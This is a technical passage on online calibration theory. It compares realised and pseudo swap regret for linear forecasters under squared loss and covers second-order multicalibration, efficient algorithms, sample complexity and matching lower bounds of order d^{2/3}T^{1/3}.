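The $T^{1/3}$ bound for the Blum–Mansour reduction covers only pseudo swap regret. People who use the forecasts see the values the forecaster drew, so *realised swap regret* measures what they could have gained. It can be larger than pseudo swap regret because rules chosen in hindsight can exploit chance patterns in the draws. For linear functions under squared loss, some forecasters still achieve the same rate for realised swap regret, which is of order $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ up to logarithmic factors.

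### How hindsight exploits the draws

Suppose a forecaster covers ten regions for 1,000 days each, and it rains on half the days in every region. Each day the forecaster tosses a fair coin and announces 0.49 or 0.51. The features indicate the region, so a linear rule can give each region its own forecast.

Pseudo swap regret counts half of every day toward each bucket. The frequency of rain is then exactly one half in every region and bucket, so the best rule always forecasts one half. Pseudo swap regret is therefore $10{,}000\times0.01^2=1$.

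The actual coin tosses put about 500 of a region's days in each bucket, and the number of rainy days among them typically differs from half by about 8. A rule chosen afterwards can use the observed frequency instead of one half, which gains about $1/8$ on average for each region and bucket. Across the 20 such combinations, realised swap regret averages about 3.5.

If contexts and outcomes are fixed in advance, the average of the maximum gains is at least the maximum average gain. Hu and colleagues therefore describe the version with the average inside the maximum as slightly weaker.

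In this example, chance adds only a little regret, which grows with the number of buckets times the number of features but not with $T$. If that were true in general, the extra regret would be no larger than the $Nd\log T$ that the copies in the reduction already contribute. The hard part is proving it for all choices of rules at once, against an adversary.

### A first bound of order $T^{3/5}$

Luo and colleagues bound the effect of chance with Freedman's inequality. This limits how far a sum of random terms can stray from the sum of their expected values, when each expectation takes the past as given. If the terms have total variance $V$, the sum strays by more than about $\sqrt{V\log(1/\delta)}+\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. Applying this to every bucket and every rule in a finite class $\mathcal F$, they find that with probability at least $1-\delta$ realised swap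 regret exceeds pseudo swap regret by at most

$$8\big(\sqrt{BT}+B\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad B=(N+1)\Big[\log|\mathcal F|+\log\frac{2(N+1)}{\delta}\Big].$$

For linear functions they use a finite cover, whose size has a logarithm of order $d\log T$. Ignoring constants, the whole bound becomes

$$\frac{T}{N^2}+Nd\log T+\sqrt{NdT\log T}.$$

The square-root term now limits how fine the grid can be. Balancing it against $T/N^2$ gives about $(T/d)^{1/5}$ grid values and realised swap regret of order $d^{2/5}T^{3/5}$, up to logarithms. With ten features and a million rounds, this rate is 10,000, while the rate for pseudo swap regret is 460. Bringing average regret below 0.01 per round takes about a million rounds for realised swap regret and 10,000 for pseudo swap regret.

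Luo and colleagues call the $T^{3/5}$ rate a limitation of their analysis and suspect that a better one exists. Two results gave good reason to think so. Without features, both kinds of swap regret can be of order $T^{1/3}$. Even with features, they prove that moving from probabilities to actual draws increases the l2 multicalibration error by at most a constant factor and an added term of order $Nd\log T$.

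The square root comes from assuming the worst case for both chance and expected loss, but the two worst cases cannot occur together. A replacement rule that stays close to the forecasts has nearly the same loss as they do, so chance can change the difference only a little. If the rule moves far from the forecasts, chance can change the difference more, but the rule also has a larger expected loss than the forecasts if they are well calibrated. A sharper analysis has to weigh the effect of chance against this larger expected loss, as Okoroafor does.

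### Bias and drift

Take any proper loss and write $\Delta(q)=\ell(q,1)-\ell(q,0)$ for the difference that the outcome makes to the loss of a forecast $q$. Since $y$ is 0 or 1,

$$\ell(q,y)=L_p(q)+(y-p)\,\Delta(q),$$

where $L_p(q)$ is again the expected loss of announcing $q$ when the true probability is $p$. Write the same equation with $p$ in place of $q$ and subtract:

$$\ell(p,y)-\ell(q,y)=\underbrace{(y-p)\big(\Delta(p)-\Delta(q)\big)}_{\text{bias}}-\underbrace{\big[L_p(q)-L_p(p)\big]}_{\text{drift}}.$$

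The left side is the gain from replacing the forecast $p$ with $q$. The bias term averages to zero if $p$ is the true probability. The drift is never negative, because the loss is proper.

For squared loss $\Delta(q)=1-2q$, and the identity reads

$$(p-y)^2-(q-y)^2=2(y-p)(q-p)-(q-p)^2.$$

For example, replacing 0.4 with 0.9 gains $0.6-0.25=0.35$ on a wet day and $-0.4-0.25=-0.65$ on a dry one. If it rains on 40% of the days with forecast 0.4, the bias terms average to zero and the replacement loses 0.25 per day on average. Moving to 0.5 instead would lose 0.01 per day.

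Let $\phi$ be a *swap rule*, which assigns a rule $\phi(p)$ from the class to each grid value $p$, and let $g(x,p)=\phi(p)(x)-p$ be the change it makes to the forecast. Define

$$\mathrm{Bias}_T(g)=\sum_{t\le T}g(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Mass}_T(g)=\sum_{t\le T}g(x_t,p_t)^2.$$

Both sums use the forecasts actually drawn. Adding up the identity over the rounds shows that the swap rule $\phi$ would have gained exactly

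$$2\,\mathrm{Bias}_T(g)-\mathrm{Mass}_T(g).$$

Realised swap regret is the largest value of this expression over all swap rules, so we can bound it by keeping the bias of every $g$ below half its mass plus a small constant.

### Second-order multicalibration

Okoroafor turns this into a definition. Let $\mathcal G$ be a set of *tests*, functions $g(x,p)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. The forecasts satisfy *$(c,a)$ second-order multicalibration* if

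$$\mathrm{Bias}_T(g)\le c\,\mathrm{Mass}_T(g)+a\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G.$$

Ordinary multicalibration also limits the correlation between tests and forecast errors, but the limit does not depend on the size of the test. That is why the l2 multicalibration error was so small for the 1% of patients whose risk was 50 percentage points higher than forecast. The test that raises the forecast by 0.5 for these patients has a bias equal to its mass, which is twice what $c=\tfrac12$ permits before adding the constant $a$.

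### The algorithm

The algorithm gives every test a weight, initially $1/|\mathcal G|$. Each round has four steps:

1. See the features $x_t$. For each grid value $p$, compute $\bar g_t(p)$, the weighted average of $g(x_t,p)$ over all tests.
2. If $\bar g_t(0)\le0$, announce 0. If $\bar g_t(1)\ge0$, announce 1. Otherwise $\bar g_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so find two neighbouring grid values $a<b$ with $\bar g_t(a)\ge0\ge\bar g_t(b)$.
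3. Draw $p_t$ from $a$ and $b$ so that $\bar g_t(p_t)$ is zero on average. This means choosing $b$ with probability $\bar g_t(a)/(\bar g_t(a)-\bar g_t(b))$. (If $\bar g_t$ is zero at one of them, announce that one.)
4. See the outcome and multiply the weight of each test by
$$\exp\big(\eta\,(y_t-p_t)\,g(x_t,p_t)-2\eta^2g(x_t,p_t)^2\big).$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$ is a fixed number of at most $1/4$.

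For squared loss, $\bar g_t(p)$ is the weighted average of the forecasts that the rules for bucket $p$ give, minus $p$. The algorithm therefore looks for a value that equals the average forecast from its own bucket's rules. The Blum–Mansour reduction handles the same circularity with a stationary distribution, but here two neighbouring values are enough.

Suppose the rules for the bucket 0.3 recommend 0.36 on average, and the rules for the bucket 0.4 recommend 0.38. Then $\bar g_t(0.3)=0.06$ and $\bar g_t(0.4)=-0.02$. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability $0.06/0.08=0.75$ and 0.3 with probability 0.25. The expected value of $(y_t-p_t)\,\bar g_t(p_t)$ is

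$$0.25\times0.7\times0.06-0.75\times0.6\times0.02=0.0015$$

if it rains, and it is also 0.0015 if it does not. Had the forecaster simply announced 0.3, rain would have made it 0.042. The opponent cannot exploit the choice of outcome, and what remains is a rounding error that a finer grid reduces.

The update in step 4 raises the weight of tests that agree with the forecast errors. Without the second term in the exponent, a test with large values would also gain weight by chance, because the exponential of a fluctuating number grows on average even when the fluctuations cancel.

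### Why the guarantee holds

The proof follows the total weight $Z_t$ of all tests, which starts at 1. It uses the inequality

$$e^{\eta z-2\eta^2g^2}\le1+\eta z-\tfrac14\eta^2g^2,$$

valid for $|z|\le|g|\le1$ and $0<\eta\le\tfrac14$. Put $z=(y_t-p_t)g(x_t,p_t)$ and average over the tests and over the draw of $p_t$. If $A_t(p)$ is the weighted average of $g(x_t,p)^2$, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{Z_{t+1}}{Z_t}\Big]\le1+\eta\,\mathbb E\big[(y_t-p_t)\,\bar g_t(p_t)\big]-\frac{\eta^2}4\,\mathbb E\big[A_t(p_t)\big].$$

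When the forecaster draws between neighbours, $\bar g_t(p_t)$ averages zero, so $y_t$ drops out of the middle term. What is left of the expectation is the grid spacing $1/N$ times the probability of $a$ times $\bar g_t(a)$. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, this is at most $\frac1N\sqrt{\mathbb E[A_t(p_t)]}$. (When the forecaster announces 0 or 1 in step 2, the expectation is not positive.) Now

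$$\frac\eta N\sqrt{\mathbb E[A_t(p_t)]}\;\le\;\frac{\eta^2}8\,\mathbb E[A_t(p_t)]+\frac2{N^2},$$

and the negative term absorbs the part containing $A_t$. The total weight therefore grows by a factor of at most $e^{2/N^2}$ per round on average. By Markov's inequality, it is at most $e^{2T/N^2}/\delta$ at the end of the game with probability at least $1-\delta$.

No single test can weigh more than all of them together, so on the same event

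$$\frac1{|\mathcal G|}\exp\big(\eta\,\mathrm{Bias}_T(g)-2\eta^2\,\mathrm{Mass}_T(g)\big)\le\frac{e^{2T/N^2}}\delta$$

for every test. Taking logarithms gives Okoroafor's guarantee:

$$\mathrm{Bias}_T(g)\;\le\;2\eta\,\mathrm{Mass}_T(g)+\frac{\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)+2T/N^2}{\eta}.$$

This bound applies to the forecasts actually drawn and holds for all tests simultaneously, so it also holds for a test chosen after seeing the draws. The $\log|\mathcal G|$ term already accounts for that choice.

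### The rate for a finite class

Suppose the comparators have values between 0 and 1, and include one test for every swap rule. There are $|\mathcal F|^{N+1}$ swap rules, because each of the $N+1$ grid values can have any rule in the class. With $\eta=\tfrac14$, the guarantee limits the bias to half the mass plus a constant. In $2\,\mathrm{Bias}_T(g)-\mathrm{Mass}_T(g)$ the mass then cancels exactly, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

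$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T(\mathcal F)\;\le\;8\Big[(N+1)\log|\mathcal F|+\log\frac1\delta+\frac{2T}{N^2}\Big].$$

The bound has the same form as the one for pseudo swap regret, with a cost for each bucket and a rounding cost that shrinks with $N^2$. The square root has gone. A grid with $N$ of order $(T/\log|\mathcal F|)^{1/3}$ balances the two costs and gives realised swap regret of order

$$T^{1/3}(\log|\mathcal F|)^{2/3}.$$

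For 1,000 rules and a million rounds, the best choice is $N=83$. The bound is then about 7,000, or 0.007 per round, and holds with probability 99%.

Okoroafor proves the same rate for every proper loss that is Lipschitz in the forecast, and shows that the exponent $1/3$ cannot be improved even for one particular class of three rules. The earlier approach, based on multicalibration, gave a rate of $T^{2/3}(\log|\mathcal F|)^{1/3}$. It controlled the bias in each bucket separately and did not use the drift.

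A round with forecast $p$ affects a swap rule's weight only through the rule that the swap rule assigns to $p$, so the weight is a product with one factor per bucket. The algorithm can therefore store $(N+1)|\mathcal F|$ factors instead of $|\mathcal F|^{N+1}$ weights, which would be far too many to store. In the example, it stores 84,000 factors.

### Linear functions

Okoroafor's online theorem requires a finite class, fixed before the game. We can replace the linear class with the finite cover from the proof by mixability, clipping all forecasts to [0, 1]. Clipping never increases a rule's loss, so a bound against the clipped rules also holds against the original linear ones.

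With $\varepsilon=1/T$, that cover has at most $(1+2RST)^d$ members, where $R$ and $S$ are again the bounds on the features and the weights, and using it costs at most $2/T$ per round. Every round belongs to just one bucket, so the approximation costs at most 2 over the whole game, however many buckets there are. Substituting the cover into the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T\;\le\;2+8\Big[(N+1)\,d\log(1+2RST)+\log\frac1\delta+\frac{2T}{N^2}\Big].$$

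With $N$ of order $(T/(d\log T))^{1/3}$, realised swap regret is of order

$$d^{2/3}\,T^{1/3}\,(\log T)^{2/3},$$

which is the rate for pseudo swap regret. The constants are worse. For ten features, a million rounds and $RS=1$, the bound is about 54,000 with probability 99%, while the bound for pseudo swap regret was 2,420.

The larger problem is running time, which grows like $T^d$ because the algorithm updates weights for every member of the cover. In this example the cover has about $10^{63}$ members. The forecaster of Luo and colleagues runs in polynomial time, but they prove only the weaker rate $d^{2/5}T^{3/5}$ for it.

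### An efficient forecaster with the same rate

Combining the two papers' ideas removes this trade-off for linear functions, although neither paper states the result. Luo and colleagues' forecaster already achieves $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ for realised swap regret if it uses the finer grid that suits pseudo swap regret, and only the analysis has to change to show this.

Choose a linear rule $f_p$ for each grid value $p$, with values between $-1$ and $1$. Let $G(f)$ be the total expected gain from replacing each forecast $p$ with $f_p(x_t)$, where the expectation is over the forecaster's draws given the past. Let $M(f)$ be the sum over rounds of the expected squared change $(f_p(x_t)-p)^2$. Now consider moving only halfway, to $\tfrac12(p+f_p(x_t))$. This halves the bias term but divides the drift by four. Writing $G(\text{half})$ for the expected gain from the halfway move, the identity for squared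 loss gives

$$G(f)=2\,G(\text{half})-\tfrac12M(f).$$

Within a bucket $p$ is constant, so the halfway rule is also linear, provided that one feature is constant and the bound on the weights leaves enough room. Its expected gain is then at most the bound $P$ on pseudo swap regret. Therefore

$$G(f)\le2P-\tfrac12M(f).$$

A rule that moves far from the forecasts pays for it with a large negative term.

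This term covers the effect of luck. In each round, the gain from using $f_p$ is at most three times the size of the change in absolute value, so its variance is at most nine times the expected squared change. A version of Freedman's inequality with a fixed learning rate then shows that the actual gain exceeds $G(f)$ by at most $\tfrac12M(f)+16\log(1/\delta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The two terms containing $M(f)$ cancel. Requiring this for every choice of one cover member per bucket, and allowing 4 for the approximation, gives

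$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T\;\le\;2P+16\Big[(N+1)\,d\log(1+2T)+\log\frac1\delta\Big]+4$$

when $RS=1$. Since $P$ is of order $Nd\log T+T/N^2$, the best grid again gives $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. The cover appears only in the proof, and the forecaster never has to list its members. With ridge regression in the copies, a grid of eight values keeps the bound below 31,000 in the example with ten features and a million rounds.

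The halfway argument needs a class in which averaging any rule with a constant gives another rule in the class. It also needs an efficient method with low external regret on weighted rounds. Many large classes, such as decision trees, have no such method, so researchers look for *oracle-efficient* algorithms, which access the class only through a solver for some simpler problem. Okoroafor leaves an oracle-efficient version of second-order multicalibration open, and notes that an ordinary learner for correlations would lose the squared term the proof relies on.

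Work on ordinary multicalibration has gone further. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an oracle-efficient algorithm whose l2 multicalibration error, with a separate function for each bucket, is of order $T^{1/3}$ for a wide range of classes. The algorithm runs two learners per grid value, one to detect positive correlations with the forecast errors and one to detect negative correlations. But a low l2 error does not limit bias relative to mass, and converting the l2 bound to a swap regret bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives only $\sqrt{T\cdot T^{1/3}}=T^{2/3}$.

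*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies data from a fixed distribution and assumes an oracle that finds the best function in the class on weighted examples. With unlimited computation, learning a predictor with l1 multicalibration error $\varepsilon$, again with a separate function for each bucket, takes about $V/\varepsilon^3$ examples, where $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. The paper's oracle-efficient algorithm uses $V/\varepsilon^4$. These results are for l1 error, so they do not determine how fast an oracle-efficient forecaster can reduce swap regret under squared loss.

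### Learning from independent samples

Swap regret has an offline counterpart, in which the learner receives $m$ independent examples from a fixed distribution and outputs a single predictor. The *excess risk* is the most that any swap rule could reduce the predictor's expected loss on a new example $(X,Y)$:

$$\sup_\phi\;\mathbb E\Big[(p-Y)^2-\big(\phi(p)(X)-Y\big)^2\Big].$$

Okoroafor converts the online algorithm into an offline learner by running it once through the sample. Before each example, the current weights define a predictor that maps any features to a distribution over the grid. The learner stores all $m$ predictors. To forecast a new case, it picks one at random and draws a value from that predictor's distribution.

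This works because the algorithm forms each stored predictor before seeing the next example. Its performance on that example is therefore an unbiased estimate of its performance on the whole population. The variance of the estimate is again at most proportional to the squared size of the test, so the drift can absorb this source of luck too. If bias and mass now stand for averages over the population, the guarantee becomes

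$$\mathrm{Bias}(g)\;\le\;5\eta\,\mathrm{Mass}(g)+\frac{2\log(12|\mathcal G|/\delta)+2m/N^2}{\eta m}.$$

Choosing $\eta=\tfrac1{10}$ makes the mass cancel as before. With the best grid, the excess risk is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}m\Big)^{2/3}.$$

Ordinary learning, which competes with the best single rule, is faster. The method based on mixability has external regret of at most $\tfrac12\log|\mathcal F|$ under squared loss. Running it through the sample and averaging its $m$ predictors gives an expected excess risk of at most $\log|\mathcal F|/(2m)$. With 1,000 rules and a million examples, $\log|\mathcal F|/m$ is about 0.000007, and the rate for swap rules is about fifty times larger, at 0.00036.

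Averaging the predictors would not work for swap rules, because the averages would form new buckets that the online guarantee does not cover. The random choice avoids this, but the same patient can then receive different scores from the same predictor on different occasions.

For linear functions, a cover fixed in advance gives an excess risk of order $(d\log m/m)^{2/3}$. Reaching an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $d/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ examples, up to logarithms, while ordinary learning takes $d/\varepsilon$. Luo and colleagues needed $d/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ for their efficient method. The halfway argument, applied to the random choice of the next example instead of the random draw of the forecast, reduces this to $d/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ as well. For ten features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that cuts the sample from a million examples to 10,000.

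## Lower bounds, and how the gap grows with horizon and number of features

No forecaster can reduce swap regret against linear functions to the $d\log T$ rate of external regret. An opponent can force swap regret of order $T^{1/3}$ with only two features, and of order $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ with $d$ features. These lower bounds match the rates of the forecasters in the last two sections up to logarithms, so the gap between the two regrets is inherent to the problem.

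### Why knowing the true probabilities does not help

Suppose the forecaster's features include the true probability of rain, $q_t$. Over a million days, $q_t$ cycles through 50 values between 0.25 and 0.75, spaced 0.01 apart, and the forecaster announces $q_t$ each day. No other forecaster has a lower expected loss.

As before, chance alone adds $p(1-p)$ to a bucket's swap regret on average, however many days the bucket holds. Here that is about 0.23 per bucket, the amount a comparator gains by shifting the bucket's forecast slightly in hindsight. A comparator that can shift each of the 50 buckets separately gains about 11.5, while one that must use the same shift every day gains only 0.23.

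The forecaster could use fewer buckets, for instance by announcing 0.405 whenever the probability is 0.40 or 0.41. Halving the number of buckets this way removes about 6 from the regret, but it also makes every forecast wrong by 0.005, so a comparator that answers $q_t$ gains $0.005^2\times10^6=25$. With $K$ different probabilities, merging neighbours removes about $0.11K$ and adds about $T/(16K^2)$, so it lowers total regret only once $K$ reaches about $T^{1/3}$. An opponent who uses about $T^{1/3}$ probabilities therefore causes regret of order $T^{1/3}$ whether or not the forecaster merges neighbours.

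A subtler strategy is to correct a bucket's frequency. If it has rained on more than 40% of the days with forecast 0.40, the forecaster can announce 0.40 on some days when the probability is only 0.39, to bring the frequency back down. A lower bound has to hold against every strategy of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of.

### The recalibration problem

The proof comes from a neighbouring problem. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, study a forecaster that receives a *hint* $q_t$ before each round, for example the output of a neural network that predicts well but is poorly calibrated. The forecaster has to meet two targets in expectation:

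- its l1 calibration error is at most $\varepsilon$ per round;
- its squared loss exceeds that of the hints by at most $\varepsilon^2$ per round.

The targets are on the same scale, because a forecast that is off by $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the expected squared loss. In one experiment, the hints come from a network that tells cats from dogs, and the experimenters flip a fifth of the labels at random in the second half of the 200,000 rounds. Recalibration reduces the $\ell_1$ error from 0.154 to 0.012 and slightly lowers the squared loss.

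Each target is easier on its own. Copying the hints gives zero excess loss, and ignoring them leaves an ordinary calibration problem. For both together, Hu, Tian and Yang give a forecaster that needs of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds, where the best earlier method needed $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and they prove that no forecaster can manage with fewer than order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. (They disclose that language models suggested the lower-bound argument, after the authors had prompted them with a related bound for multicalibration.)

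The hard instance is the example above with a spacing of $\varepsilon$. The hints cycle through a grid between $1/4$ and $3/4$, and each outcome is an independent coin flip with probability $q_t$. Each of the roughly $1/(2\varepsilon)$ grid values appears about $2\varepsilon T$ times. A forecaster that copies the hints has a calibration error of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ per round from chance alone, and this falls to $\varepsilon$ when $T$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The remaining step is to show that no other strategy reaches error $\varepsilon$ in fewer rounds.

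### Why no strategy gets there sooner

Let $\mu_v=\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(y_t-q_t)$ be the surplus of events in bucket $v$, compared with the number that the hints predicted. The total gap between outcomes and forecasts in the bucket is $\mu_v$ plus the sum of $q_t-p_t$, so

$$\sum_v n_v|v-\bar y_v|\;\ge\;\sum_v|\mu_v|-\sum_t|p_t-q_t|.$$

Since the hints are the true probabilities, the expected excess loss equals the expected value of $\sum_t(p_t-q_t)^2$. If this is at most $\varepsilon^2T$, then the expected value of the last sum is at most $\varepsilon T$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A forecaster that meets both targets must therefore keep the expected total surplus $\sum_v|\mu_v|$ below $2\varepsilon T$.

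How small can the forecaster make the surpluses? If the rounds in a bucket were fixed in advance, $|\mu_v|$ would be of order $\sqrt{n_v}$. But the forecaster decides as it goes along which rounds to put in which bucket, and it might, for example, abandon a value as soon as its surplus returns to zero. The proof handles this by comparing moments. The average of $\mu_v^2$ is at least $\tfrac{3}{16}$ of the bucket's expected size, whatever the forecaster does. For $|\mu_v|$ to be small on average despite this, the surplus would have to be near zero most of the time and enormous on rare occasions, which a bound on the average of $\mu_v^4$ excludes. Adding up the buckets gives

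$$\mathbb E\sum_v|\mu_v|\;\ge\;c\,\frac{T^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\sum_v n_v^2}}$$

for some constant $c>0$, apart from a small correction in the denominator.

The forecaster's only remaining option is to make $\sum_v n_v^2$ large by using a few very large buckets, but these increase its excess loss. Suppose a bucket contains $a$ more rounds than its own hint supplies. The two neighbouring hints, at distance $\varepsilon$, can supply at most about $4\varepsilon T$ rounds between them, the next two, at distance $2\varepsilon$, can supply as many again, and so on. The extra rounds therefore add at least $\varepsilon a^2/(8T)$ to the excess loss, up to rounding. If the total excess loss is limited to $\varepsilon^2T$, the forecaster can raise $\sum_v n_v^2$ only to order $\varepsilon T^2$, which buckets of equal size would also give.

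The total surplus is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. Both targets require it to be below $2\varepsilon T$, and this is possible only if $T$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. (The argument assumes that forecasts lie on the same grid as the hints. Rounding any other forecasts to that grid changes only the constants, so a finer grid does not help the forecaster.)

### From recalibration to swap regret

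Okoroafor derives a lower bound on swap regret from this result, with a class of only three rules. The context is a pair $(q,s)$, where $q$ is the hint and $s$ is a small number, and the rules are

$$f_0=q,\qquad f_+=q+s,\qquad f_-=q-s.$$

The opponent plays the hard instance with $s=\varepsilon/2$ in every round. Suppose a forecaster keeps its expected swap regret to at most $rT$. Then:

1. *Answer $q$ in every bucket.* This comparator gains exactly the forecaster's excess loss over the hints. The expected excess loss, and with it the average of $(p_t-q_t)^2$, is therefore at most $r$ per round.
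2. *In each bucket, answer $q+s$ if the surplus $\mu_v$ is positive and $q-s$ if it is negative.* Since
$$(q-y)^2-(q\pm s-y)^2=\pm2s(y-q)-s^2,$$
this comparator gains the excess loss plus $2s\sum_v|\mu_v|-s^2T$. The excess loss is never negative on average, so the expected total surplus is at most $(r+s^2)T/(2s)$.
3. *Bound the calibration error.* It is at most the total surplus plus $\sum_t|p_t-q_t|$, which comes to $(r+s^2)/(2s)+\sqrt r$ per round.
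4. *Try $r=\varepsilon^2/64$.* The calibration error is then at most $0.39\varepsilon$ per round and the excess loss at most $\varepsilon^2/64$. The forecaster would meet both recalibration targets, which is impossible if $T\le c_0\varepsilon^{-3}$ for a certain constant $c_0$.

Expected swap regret must therefore exceed $\varepsilon^2T/64$. With $\varepsilon=(c_0/T)^{1/3}$, the largest value that step 4 allows, this is a constant times $T^{1/3}$.

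All three rules are linear in the two features $q$ and $s$, with weights $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The bound therefore holds for the linear class with $d=2$, where external regret is only of order $\log T$. It applies to realised swap regret, averaged over the forecaster's draws and the outcomes. The opponent can fix all the hints beforehand and decide the outcomes by coin flips, so the gap arises even when the opponent does not react to the forecaster.

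The proofs establish the exponent but give little information about the actual size of the regret. Their constants give a lower bound of about $10^{-7}\,T^{1/3}$, which is 0.00001 after a million rounds. The regret of 11.5 in the example with 50 probabilities is a better guide to the size of the effect, although it applies only to the forecaster that announces the true probabilities.

### How the lower bound grows with the number of features

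Okoroafor's theorem concerns one fixed class, so it does not show how swap regret depends on $d$. No published lower bound for squared loss appears to show this either, but a short derivation gives the dependence by repeating the same game several times.

Divide the $T$ rounds into $m$ blocks of equal length. All blocks share the feature $q$, but each has its own copy of the feature $s$, which is zero outside the block. In block $j$ the context is

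$$x_t=(q_t,\;0,\ldots,0,\;s,\;0,\ldots,0),$$

with $s$ in the position that belongs to block $j$. There are $d=m+1$ features. A linear rule with weights $(1,\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_m)$, where each $\tau_j$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, predicts $q_t+\tau_js$ in block $j$.

Consider the bucket of rounds with forecast 0.4, which may contain rounds from every block. The comparator chooses one linear rule for the whole bucket, but the weight $\tau_j$ affects only the rounds from block $j$. The comparator can therefore choose between $q$, $q+s$ and $q-s$ separately in each block, and the gains add up:

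$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T(\text{linear})\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^m\mathrm{SwapReg}_{\text{block }j}\big(q,\;q+s,\;q-s\big).$$

Each block is a new game of $T/m$ rounds. The outcomes are independent coin flips, so what the forecaster saw in earlier blocks does not help. By the bound for three rules, each block contributes at least order $(T/m)^{1/3}$ on average, and the total is at least of order

$$m\left(\frac Tm\right)^{1/3}=m^{2/3}\,T^{1/3}.$$

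With $m=d-1$ this is $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, which matches the upper bound except for the upper bound's factor of $(\log T)^{2/3}$. The bound on three rules applies only when each block is long enough, so $T$ must be at least a constant times $d$.

The weight vector in this argument has length $\sqrt{m+1}$, which grows with the number of features. If the class allows only weight vectors up to a fixed length, the opponent can multiply the block features by $\sqrt m$, so that the comparators need weights of only $\pm1/\sqrt m$. The features must also stay bounded, and since $s$ is of order $(m/T)^{1/3}$, the scaled feature $s\sqrt m$ is bounded only if $T$ is at least of order $d^{5/2}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 300 rounds for 10 features and 100,000 for 100.

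The rate is lower for shorter horizons. With bounded weights and features, gradient descent has external regret of order $\sqrt T$ however many features there are. If the copies in the Blum–Mansour reduction use gradient descent, their total regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$, and the best grid gives pseudo swap regret of order $T^{3/5}$, as it did when the forecaster treated grid values as unrelated actions. This is smaller than $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ exactly when $T$ is below $d^{5/2}$. At those horizons, an opponent can force realised swap regret of order $T^{3/5}$ using only $T^{2/5}$ features, one for each block. So for a fixed bound on the weights, extra features no longer change the rate once $d$ exceeds $T^{2/5}$, which is about 250 for a million rounds.

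### The size of the gap

Dividing the rate for swap regret by the rate for external regret gives

$$\frac{(d\log T)^{2/3}\,T^{1/3}}{d\log T}=\left(\frac{T}{d\log T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Up to logarithms, the ratio of swap regret to external regret is $(T/d)^{1/3}$, which is also the number of grid intervals $N$ that the forecaster in the upper bound uses. Competing with a separate rule in each interval incurs about as much regret as solving $N$ separate external-regret problems.

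The following table gives both rates with constants dropped, so that only comparisons between entries mean anything:

| Rounds | Features | External: $d\ln T$ | Swap: $(d\ln T)^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ | Ratio | External per round | Swap per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 10 | 138 | 2,670 | 19 | 0.00014 | 0.0027 |
| $10^6$ | 100 | 1,380 | 12,400 | 9 | 0.0014 | 0.012 |
| $10^9$ | 10 | 207 | 35,000 | 169 | 0.0000002 | 0.000035 |
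| $10^9$ | 100 | 2,070 | 163,000 | 78 | 0.000002 | 0.00016 |

More features increase both regrets but reduce the ratio. In the upper bound, the ratio falls because the forecaster uses a coarser grid when there are more features, so it has fewer rules to learn. In the block construction, each feature $s$ is active for about $T/d$ rounds, and a game of that length allows only about $(T/d)^{1/3}$ distinguishable probabilities. The ratio therefore depends mainly on the number of rounds per feature, and roughly doubles when that number grows eightfold.

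The ratio alone can mislead someone deciding whether to aim for low swap regret. With 10 features, going from a million to a billion rounds raises the ratio from 19 to 169, but average swap regret falls from 0.0027 to 0.000035, so the gap per round nearly disappears. At a million rounds, going from 10 to 100 features halves the ratio but increases the gap per round from about 0.0025 to 0.011. The gap per round is largest when data are scarce relative to the number of features, which is also where external regret is high.

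### Without features, the answer is still open

In the hard instance, a forecaster can keep swap regret small if the comparators cannot depend on the hints. If it forecasts $1/2$ every day, its single bucket is almost perfectly calibrated because the hints average $1/2$, and its swap regret against constants is about 0.23 for any horizon. With the hints as a feature, the same forecasts have swap regret of about $T/48$, because a comparator can output $q_t$.

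For swap regret against constants, which equals the l2 calibration error, the best known upper bound is of order $T^{1/3}$ up to logarithms. The known lower bounds are much smaller and come from work on the l1 calibration error. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best lower bound on the l1 error was only $\sqrt T$ for many years. Qiao and Valiant raised it to $T^{0.528}$ in 2021, and Dagan, Daskalakis and four co-authors to $T^{0.54389}$ in 2025.

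The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts these results. The l1 error is at most $\sqrt{T\cdot\mathrm{SwapReg}_T}$, so an l1 error of at least order $T^a$ implies

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{SwapReg}_T]\;\ge\;c\,\frac{(T^a)^2}{T}=c\,T^{2a-1}.$$

The old bound with $a=1/2$ therefore gives only a constant, while $a=0.54389$ gives $T^{0.0878}$. Any positive power of $T$ eventually outgrows $\log T$, so swap regret is eventually larger than external regret even without features. Ignoring constants, however, $T^{0.0878}$ does not overtake $\log T$ until $T$ passes $10^{18}$. After a million rounds it is 3.4, compared with 100 for the upper bound $T^{1/3}$.

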